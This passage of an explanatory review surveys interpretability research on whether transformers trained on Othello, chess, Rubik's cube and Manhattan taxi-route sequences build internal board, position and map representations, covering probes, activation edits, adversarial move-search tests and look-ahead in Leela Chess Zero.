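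Linear and nonlinear probes could read the board in every version, but each simplification made it harder to change the network's moves by editing what the probes read. Even the first version had this effect, although its legal moves still depend on the whole board. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network compresses its history into a board only when accurate prediction puts enough pressure on it to do so. Otherwise, a readable board can be a by-product of activations organised in some other way. The size of the network matters too. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks with as few as one layer and one attention head that still played legal moves. Editing the board had little effect in their shallow networks, even where probes could read it accurately.

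The network may represent the board partly because doing so helps it predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction at that position, not at later ones. The myopic Othello network represented the board much more weakly. This fits Maar's finding that later positions copy ownership from earlier ones, since a board computed at move 20 can be reused at move 21. However, myopic training was less stable and produced a worse player, so the weaker board representation might reflect a weaker network in general.

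### One network, several sets of rules

Large language models learn from text about many situations with different rules, while Othello-GPT learned a single game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on pairs of games to see whether they would form one board or two. A game in their framework consists of a starting position, a test for which moves are legal and a procedure for updating the board. They paired ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three others:

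- NoMidFlip has the same start and the same test for legal moves, but a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the enclosed line. The boards diverge once somebody captures three or more discs in a row.
- DelFlank starts from a more spread-out position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs and removes captured discs from the board.
- Iago is Classic with the tokens scrambled, so that the token for one square now stands for another.

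Each mixed network saw 20 million games of each kind, with no label to identify the game. To compare performance across games with different numbers of legal moves, Chawla and colleagues used the score

1 − D(P ‖ Q) / D(P ‖ U),

where P is the ideal prediction, Q is the network's and U gives every move the same probability. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction 1. Every network scored above 0.98 on every game that it had learned.

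They then trained a separate linear probe for each game on the same network's activations. For each square and state, they compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The network might store the two boards in the same arrangement but rotated relative to each other, so they also searched for the rotation that best aligned the two sets of directions.

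| Game paired with Classic | Similarity as found | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in most layers | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Randomly shuffled directions | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The high figure for NoMidFlip is the least surprising, since the same list of moves usually gives almost the same board in both games. The Iago result is more informative because the same tokens mean different things in Iago and Classic, yet the network arranged the two games' boards in almost exactly the same way. Chawla and colleagues fed the network Classic games, rotated the activations partway through the network, and compared its output with the right moves for the matching Iago games. One fixed rotation worked almost perfectly at any layer except the last. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far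 worse than guessing.

Similar directions can play different roles in the computation, so the researchers also repeated the editing experiments across games. Directions from the Classic probe changed the network's moves in the other game nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The network evidently did not keep a separate board representation for each game.

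A shared board creates a difficulty when the same list of moves is legal in two games but leads to a different board in each. An ideal predictor would then weight the legal moves of each game by how likely that game is. For Classic and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced the network's solution to a small circuit. Neurons in the fourth of the eight layers write a signal for the squares on which the two boards would differ, and one attention head and the neurons in the fifth layer pass it on. The researchers could push the network towards either game by adding a vector to these components. Before the intervention, Classic's moves received 0.48 of the probability given to moves legal in only one of the two games. This share rose to 0.68 when they pushed towards Classic and fell to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. The same intervention on the next most important head in the fifth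 layer had no effect.

Switching off the whole circuit lowered the probability on legal moves only slightly on average, from 0.999 to 0.964, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in a test of overall legality. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

The pairing of Classic with DelFlank gave a different result. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random game rarely stays legal under Classic rules for long. Of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and probably none after move 12. A longer list that is legal in both games is therefore almost certain to be Classic. On such lists, the probe for the Classic board was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, while the probe for the DelFlank board, which is very accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, was only 67% accurate.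 Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised that to 77% and also shifted the predicted moves towards DelFlank, but the same push in the fifth layer had almost no effect on the moves. The network had learned to track both kinds of board, but it represented both accurately at the same time only where that was useful for predicting moves in the training games.

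## Chess: a readable board that the model may not use

In the Othello experiments, probes recovered the board less accurately from the network trained on championship games than from the one trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship network had been trained on too few games. Chess was a good way to check this because people have published billions of chess games online. Karvonen took 16 million from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the Othello championship collection.

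### The board and the players' strength

Karvonen's two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, read each game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. "Nf3" means a knight moved to f3, but the text leaves out where the knight came from. The larger transformer made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is rated about 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched any training game by the tenth turn.

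A square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, six for each player. Karvonen's linear probes, which used the "mine" and "yours" labels that had worked in Othello, classified 99.6% of squares correctly from the 16-layer network and 99.1% from the 8-layer one. Probes on untrained networks classified about 75% correctly, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold the piece that started there.

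Player skill is another latent variable, present in human games but not in random ones. No single move is enough to determine it, but it helps predict moves because weak players blunder more often. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy. The board was easiest to read at the sixth layer of the 8-layer network and the twelfth of the 16-layer one, whereas skill was easiest to read at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate then affects which move it predicts.

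To test whether the network uses the board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream at several layers, and sampled five moves, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the network kept moving it. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. Some of the remaining failures probably come from the edit itself, which also made other pieces harder to read. When Karvonen searched for the best strength of edit in each position, about 98% of moves were legal, but that search relied on knowing the correct answer.

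Karvonen also changed how well the network played by editing its activations. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference, a skill vector, to the network's activations as it played Stockfish. From the normal starting position, this raised the 16-layer network's score only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 11.9%, but that drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because damaging a network also makes it play badly. The most informative result came from games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the vector raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classed 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, so the network apparently played badly in them partly because it was predicting what weak players would do.

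### Opponents that look for illegal moves

A network that is legal 99.8% of the time on ordinary games may still fail on games that somebody has chosen to expose its errors. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built programs that search for such games. Their standard is *soundness*. Let W(s) be the set of legal next moves after a list of moves s, and let m(s) be the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

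m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal list s after which the game continues.

Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering a world is stricter because it also requires the model to be able to produce every legal move. A model that could produce only one legal move in each position, and no illegal ones, would be sound but would not recover chess. A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound. Balogh and Jelasity chose soundness, the weaker standard, because theoretical results rule out a general method for learning the exact set of valid sequences from examples, while learning to produce only valid ones is possible in principle.

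They trained 24 models, each with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, on six collections of games. Three collections contained random games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The other three contained purposeful games, with 500,000 high-quality games in one, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other engines in another, and 16 million human games from Lichess in the third. On each collection, they trained one model to predict the next token and another to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations. They then trained a second version of both with a linear board probe attached, adjusting the network and the probe together so that the board became easy to read. On unseen games, the share of the models' moves that were legal ranged from 94.65% to 99.98%.

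In the tests, the model played Black and always chose its most probable move. Five opponents took turns as White, and all of them made only legal moves:

- The random mover picked any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent played the legal move that the model itself rated most probable for White.
- The detour opponent, borrowed from Vafa and colleagues, played the legal move that the model rated least probable.
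- The board-state oracle played the move after which a probe would misread the board most badly.
- The illegal-move oracle tried out each legal move and looked at the probabilities that the model would then give to illegal replies.

For a possible move a, the illegal-move oracle computes the score

f(a) = the largest value of M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b,

where M(b | s, a) is the model's probability for b after the list s followed by a. It plays the move with the highest score. If one move leaves the model with a 2% chance of its likeliest illegal reply and another leaves it with 30%, the oracle prefers the second, even if it loses a queen.

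Each opponent played 1,000 games against each model, and each game started from the first ten moves of a different training game. An attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or declared that an unfinished game was over. The table shows the success rates against two of the models trained on next-token prediction. In the last column, the games started with 60 random legal moves instead of moves from a training game.

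| Opponent | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Cooperative | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Detour | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 38–39% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The model trained on 10 million random games had made legal moves 99.86% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly at that rate, it would make an illegal move in about 7% of games in which it played 50 moves. The illegal-move oracle beat it in 97.2% of games, which lasted an average of about 51 moves after the opening, counting both sides.

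The 97.2% figure combines two kinds of error. Only 44.5% of the games ended with an illegal move, while in 50.2% the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. Both errors count against soundness because they break the rules, but predicting an early ending does not involve moving a piece that isn't there. The share of illegal moves was higher for models trained on less data. The oracle forced an illegal move in 84.2% of games against the model trained on 500,000 random games.

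Failure rates can also mislead when games differ in length. Against the random mover, the Lichess model trained on next-token prediction failed in 10.7% of games, while the one trained on all legal moves failed in 91.4%. But the next-token model's games lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, presumably because it soon checkmated its random opponent. The other model had learned to treat good and bad moves alike, and its games lasted 132 moves. No training game exceeded 150 moves, and many models began to fail abruptly once a game passed that length.

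Balogh and Jelasity take this sudden failure as a sign that the models do not use an abstract board, since a board works the same way however long the game is. A simpler explanation is that the input becomes meaningless past the training length, even for a network that tracks the board perfectly. Models of this design add a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond that length. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models of another design, which encodes position differently. Some of those could still make legal moves past move 150, although as a group they were even less sound.

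Against the Lichess model, the illegal-move oracle's success rate rose from under 39% to 66.7% when games opened with 20 random moves, 78.5% with 40 and 86.4% with 60. Karvonen's networks also played worse after random openings. Predicting weak players' moves could explain the worse play but not the illegal moves, because weak players' recorded moves are legal too. The Lichess model's good record therefore depended partly on games staying close to human play.

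Networks may have trouble tracking the board as well as using it. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to output the complete position after every move of 10 million human games, then tested them on random legal play. Accuracy on human games largely levelled off by 18 million parameters. On random games of the same lengths, clear differences in accuracy between designs remained up to the largest size, about 43 million. So even networks trained directly on the board can track it better in the kinds of position people reach than in those reached by random play.

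### Whether the moves depend on the probed board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board read by the probe plays no causal role in predicting the next move. They point out that the board-state oracle is a weak opponent. It led games into positions where the probe made more errors, but it succeeded less often than the random mover against the model trained on 10 million random games.

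They also looked at the illegal moves that this oracle provoked. If the model were choosing moves from a misread board, these moves should be legal on the board that the probe reads. In the twelve models with the most training data, only 2.3% to 19.3% of these moves were legal on that board. (The paper's text defines this percentage the other way round, but only the definition in the table's caption fits the conclusion.) The board that the probe read was usually accurate enough to rule out the move the model made.

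Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients, the directions in which a small change to the activations would most affect an error. One gradient was for the probe's error and the other for the error in predicting the next token. The gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine between 0 and 0.034 in every model. They infer that the board and the next move rely on independent parts of the activations.

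All of this evidence comes from the last layer. After that layer, the network only takes a weighted sum of the activations for each token. Deciding whether a bishop can reach a square means combining the contents of several squares, which a weighted sum can't do in general. The network must therefore have already computed most of what it needs about legal moves, and a board that is still readable there may be left over from earlier layers.

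The effect of Karvonen's edits depended heavily on the layer. The table gives the share of moves that were legal when Karvonen removed a piece from the 8-layer network's board representation at one layer only. Without any edit, 41.0% were legal.

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

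An edit at layer 5 worked in most cases, but an experiment confined to layer 8 of the same network would have suggested that the board had almost no effect on the moves. The best layer also varies between networks. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that, in a language model trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the activations at the answer position with those from another board changed the move at layer 25 of 28 but not at layers 13, 17 or 21. This replacement carries over everything stored at that position, perhaps including a move already chosen, so it is a less specific test than deleting one piece. Still, the result is a reason to try every layer instead of assuming that the middle ones are right.

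The small cosines are also weak evidence. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d from zero, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions, so nearly right angles are expected by default. They are compatible with independence, but they do not rule out a connection more complicated than a shared direction. For example, the Classic and Iago boards that Chawla and colleagues compared looked unrelated until rotated. Moreover, in models trained on actual games, much of the error in predicting the next token comes from not knowing which legal move the player chose. A more accurate board would do little to reduce that part of the error, even in a network that relied on its board completely.

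A model can have the right board and still make an illegal move by misapplying the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the models' errors into types, only two of which clearly imply a wrong board: moving a piece from an empty square and moving one of the opponent's pieces. The illegal-move oracle more often provoked errors about the rules, such as moving a piece in a direction it cannot go or failing to answer a check. This is consistent with a network that fails mainly at the step from board to move, but it doesn't show whether that step uses the board imperfectly or mostly bypasses it. For models trained on only 500,000 games, however, between 25.8% and 57.5% of the illegal moves made under the board-state oracle were legal on the probed board, so a misread board could explain a good part of their errors.

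The probes were also imperfect. They used the labels "white" and "black", which had worked poorly for linear probes in Othello. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the probe classified 95.5% of squares correctly, but only 88.1% without the easy empty squares. An opponent that makes such a probe fail may be exploiting the probe's weaknesses while barely affecting any board representation the network uses.

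The models trained together with a probe avoid this last problem and are the best evidence for Balogh and Jelasity's view. With 10 million random games, the joint probe's accuracy rounded to 100%, yet the illegal-move oracle still succeeded in 97.6% of games. A near-perfect board at the last layer did not prevent illegal moves. It remains open whether the models use a board at earlier layers, because Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations. Deleting pieces at each layer, as Karvonen did, would be a more direct test.

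### Training on the state as well as the moves

Balogh and Jelasity call the benefit of training with a board probe negligible, which is about right for familiar openings but not after 60 random moves. From those positions, the random mover beat the Lichess model in 34.3% of games when the model had trained with the probe and 49.5% when it had not. The illegal-move oracle beat it in 79.7% of games with probe training and 86.4% without. Learning the board explicitly may have helped most when the model could rely less on human patterns.

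Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit with Rubik's cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They gave transformers the colours of a scrambled cube and trained them to produce the shortest list of turns that solves it. The input includes the starting position but not the positions after each turn, so the latent state is the cube partway through the solution. They trained some networks only to predict turns, others to predict the cube's colours after random turns before learning to solve it, and a third group to predict turns and colours together.

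The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts each cube several times and is trained to make the successful attempts more likely. The table shows how often the networks solved the ordinary 3×3×3 cube within three turns of the shortest solution. For the middle column, the researchers continued training on turns, with as much extra data as reinforcement learning used.

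| Training | First half of the data | All of the data | First half, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then turns | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Turns and colours together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Explicit training on the state also made the cube easier to read with linear probes and the networks easier to steer. Gupta and colleagues replaced the represented cube with a different one, equally far from being solved, and checked whether the network's next turn suited the new cube. This worked more often in networks that had trained on colours, which suggests that those networks relied more on the represented state.

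Across 41 networks with different amounts of training on colours, those with higher probe accuracy tended to gain more from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3 cube. Excluding the group of networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised these to 0.94 and 0.84. This does not prove that the better representation caused the gains, because the networks with more training on colours also had more training overall. The networks that learned turns and colours together give stronger evidence, because they used the same cubes and solutions as the networks that learned only turns.

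State training helped a lot with cubes and little with chess, probably because the chess models had less to gain. Probes could already read about 95% of squares from chess models trained on at least 10 million random games or 16 million human games, without any training on the board itself. In a set of shorter cube experiments, probes of networks that had never been trained to predict colours were only 39% accurate for the small cube and 56% for the large one, where guessing among six colours would score about 17%. The tasks also differ. Every turn of a cube is legal, and a good one depends on the arrangement of the whole puzzle, whereas a chess model can often find a legal move from a small part of the board. The location of the training signal can't be the whole reason, since both studies applied it at the last layer.

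### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network receives the board directly, so the network does not need to reconstruct the position. In normal play, the engine combines the network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. They tested whether it represents the move it should make after the opponent's reply, which is not given in the input.

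The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each square. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that have one best line of play and that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is White's second and the third in the line, and it is the first to involve h4.

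If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter more than those for most other squares. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing one piece. They chose changes that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for a single square from the changed position's run into the original's. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

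They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Removing that one connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A small probe, modelled on the way this head compares squares, identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

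These results apply to hard tactical puzzles that the network gets right. The selection also favoured sacrifices, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the effects were weaker in other puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one continuation. Cruz's probes were much less accurate at the last layer, probably because the network's output needs only the next move. Probing only that layer would have underestimated the look-ahead, just as editing the last layer underestimated the role of the board in Karvonen's network.

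Look-ahead can also work normally when the network plays the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, for each layer, the move the same network would choose if its computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The squares of future moves still mattered in these puzzles, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The late layers had shifted towards safer play, and 87.3% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

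In some of them, the correct move was still the top choice just before the last layer, and removing the single connection in layer 12 made it lose the top spot in 29.9% of the cases where look-ahead was present. The represented future move therefore affected the computation even though the network played a different move. A chess model with a readable board could make an illegal move in the same way, if the board contributed to the choice but other influences overrode it.

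## Manhattan taxi rides: a broken map or a faithful one

Two groups studied the same network, trained on routes through Manhattan, and disagreed about whether it had an accurate map of the city. Vafa and colleagues, who trained it in 2024, judged from its routes that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map that the network used to choose its turns. The two groups' measurements are largely compatible, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as having a map.

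### Directions in, the next turn out

Vafa and colleagues started from public records of taxi rides in early 2014, which list where each ride began and ended but not the route. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with at most one exit from each intersection in each of eight compass directions. They then generated routes in three ways:

- Shortest paths connect the two ends of a real taxi ride by the shortest route.
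- Noisy shortest paths do the same after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic.
- Random walks ignore the taxi records. They start at a random intersection and take random legal exits for up to 100 steps.

Each training example contains the start, the destination, a list of directions such as "N, NW, E" and an end marker. Intersections appear only as arbitrary labels, without coordinates or a list of streets. The hidden state is the taxi's current intersection, and the network is given this only at the start of the ride. Vafa and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each kind of route, with 12 layers for the shortest paths and 48 for the other two.

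All three models did well by the usual measures. For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Each model's most probable turn was legal almost 100% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% on an untrained network.

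### What a legal next turn leaves untested

In cumulative Connect-4, the disc-dropping game from the first section, a model that ignores the board still predicts legal moves in more than 99% of states. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 heights makes it full, so the share of states in which none of the seven columns is full is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

Accepting every column is exactly right in these states and wrong in the others.

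Looking further ahead helps only if the test uses continuations that distinguish between positions. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two positions on a smaller board that allow the same next moves. A sequence of four moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that if a system has finitely many states and its description contains no redundant ones, then for any two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose a town has a single street, with intersections A, B, C and D from west to east. A taxi can go east or west from both B and C, so one move isn't enough to distinguish them. But "east, east" is legal from B and illegal from C, because the street ends at D.

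Vafa and colleagues call the set of continuations that are legal from both states the *Myhill–Nerode interior*. The *boundary* contains the continuations that are legal from only one state, each ending at the first turn that is illegal from the other. For B and C, "east" is in the interior and "east, east" is on the boundary. They built two tests on this idea.

The *compression* test compares two routes to the same state. A taxi can reach B by going east from A, or by going west twice from D. If both rides have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after either route. If it accepts "east, east" after one and rejects it after the other, it does not treat the two routes as leading to the same state.

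The *distinction* test uses routes to different states, such as B and C, and compares the model's boundary with the true one. Recall is the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model accepts from the right state and rejects from the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. The Connect-4 model that always predicts uniformly has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation from every state.

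A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the model accepted them after the other route in the pair. The pair fails if even one token in any of the 30 falls below the threshold. This test is strict enough that, if each continuation had 80 turns and errors were independent, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 per turn would make about half of all pairs fail.

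| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but often fails to recognise that two routes lead to the same one, although its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only one turn ahead. Changing the threshold does not fix this. At one in a million, compression rises to 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11 because the model then accepts too many illegal continuations.

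The low distinction scores of the other two models are harder to interpret. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. It would therefore fail to recover the map by Vafa and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to accept every legal continuation. In random walks, almost any legal turn can come next, so the random-walk model is the fairest test of whether prediction produces a map.

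### The map drawn from the model's routes

To visualise the problem, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They had each model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced them on the real map. Whenever a route took a turn that did not exist, their algorithm added a false street in that direction. It chose the endpoint within a fixed distance that let it trace the longest stretch of the remaining route.

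The resulting map looked little like Manhattan. For the random-walk model, it included streets labelled north-west that led east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors in following an accurate map could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled random turns at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

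This comparison rules out random slips in writing down directions, but not errors in tracking the taxi's position. After a mislabelled turn, the rest of the route still fits the streets around the true position, so the algorithm only has to add a short false street. If the model has the taxi's position wrong, its later turns may fit streets in another part of the city, and the algorithm has to add a longer street to get there. Beckmann and colleagues point out that a map reconstructed from outputs cannot show whether the model's own map is wrong or the model is applying a good map at the wrong position.

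The detour tests needed no reconstruction. As each model generated a route, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid when they chose the replacements at random.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
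| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the researchers instead chose the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the random-walk model's success rate with 75% of turns replaced fell to 51%. This was still far better than the other two models' success rates with 10% of turns replaced.

MIT's public account, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), blurred this difference by reporting that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. It quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The experiment replaced 1% of turns and closed no streets. Accuracy fell that much only in models trained on shortest or noisy shortest paths, and replacing 1% of turns did not affect the random-walk model.

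Othello shows the same dependence on training data. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had released. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship one scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Vafa's explanation, in the MIT article, is that random play includes the bad moves that champions avoid. (The researchers also gave language models puzzles about seating arrangements, which a later section covers.)

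### The intersections and streets inside the model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues released. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction in the activations that represents that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

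Vafa and colleagues' probe had already read the position about as well, so readability was never in dispute. The open question was whether the network used what the probe read. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by "teleporting" the taxi:

1. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but in different directions.
2. They gave the network a ride that had just arrived at X.
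3. At layer 11, they subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T, leaving the input unchanged.
4. They checked whether the network's next turn was the one that leads from T to the destination.

In 200 such scenes, the network chose that turn 93.0% of the time with the edit and never without it. When the researchers added the directions for random intersections instead, it chose that turn 8.0% of the time. Across all eligible scenes, the edit succeeded at least once for 99.3% of the testable intersections, and in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of them. The network therefore uses its representation of position to choose turns.

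To have a map, the network needs to represent the streets as well as a position, including which exits each intersection has and where they lead. To read the exits, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations at a later layer for each intersection and applied the network's own output step to the averages, as if the computation had ended there. When they counted every turn with a probability above 1% as an exit, they got exactly the right set of exits for 99.4% of intersections.

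The researchers used two tests to check whether the network represents where streets lead. In the steering test, they gave the network a nearly blank ride, with average activations in place of the start and destination. They then added one intersection's activation direction, supplied a turn, and measured which intersection's activation direction grew most. Among 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight possible turns to predict, from activations during ordinary rides, where that turn would lead. For intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the correct answers.

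The probes show that the streets can be read from the network, but not that the network uses them. Steering relies on the network's own computation, but in a highly artificial setting. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, the share of steering tests in which the correct intersection ranked in the top five fell from 59.3% to 32.2% between two late checkpoints, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They therefore treat successful steering as good evidence for streets, but don't treat failure as evidence against them. The evidence for streets is strong, but less complete than the evidence for intersections.

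### Keeping track of the taxi and its destination

The network computes its position partly from its recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information stored at earlier steps of rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept that information for only the last six steps, accuracy was 91.7%. When they instead removed information about past turns, it was 99.0%. The network evidently updates its earlier position instead of retracing the whole ride at every step, much as the Othello network seems to copy the owners of squares from earlier moves.

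To reach a destination, the network must also choose among the legal exits. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations in which the angle gives the compass bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1°. When they set this "goal compass" to a bearing they chose, the taxi headed roughly that way. When they removed it, the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%. More than 99% of turns were still legal, so the network can follow real streets without heading for its destination.

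### How an accurate map produces an illegal turn

The network stores its intersections in *superposition*, which means that it fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Its residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of them contain 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions. The angle between each direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48°, so activations that point strongly towards one intersection also point partly towards others.

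Suppose the taxi is at intersection T. Let w be the strength of the activations in T's direction, and let c be the cosine between that direction and the one for a wrong intersection, W. Because the directions overlap, W automatically gets a score of cw. The rest of the activations adds some interference, n. The network's activations then favour the wrong intersection when

cw + n > w, or equivalently n > (1 − c)w.

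A weak position signal therefore makes mistakes easier by reducing the interference needed for any given wrong intersection to win and by allowing less similar intersections to win. In one group of failures, the median w was 244 and the median c was 0.38, so interference of about 151 would be enough for the wrong intersection to win. If w were 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals in a later experiment, the same intersection would need about 316. Typical interference is lower than either figure, but thousands of intersections are competing, and a mistake requires only one of them to receive an unusually large amount.

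The network raises the probability of turns that are legal at the intersection its activations favour and lowers the probability of the rest. If its activations favour W, and W has an exit to the north-east but T does not, the network may produce an illegal turn to the north-east, even though it represents the exits of both intersections correctly.

Many of these mistakes do no harm because intersections that offer the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their exits, and 91% of the intersections had a direction closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. An intersection that the network confuses with the true one is therefore likely to have the same exits. In the mild mistakes from which the network recovered, the median cosine was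 0.65, and the two intersections typically shared all their legal turns. The network could then fix its position at later steps, using the correct positions stored earlier.

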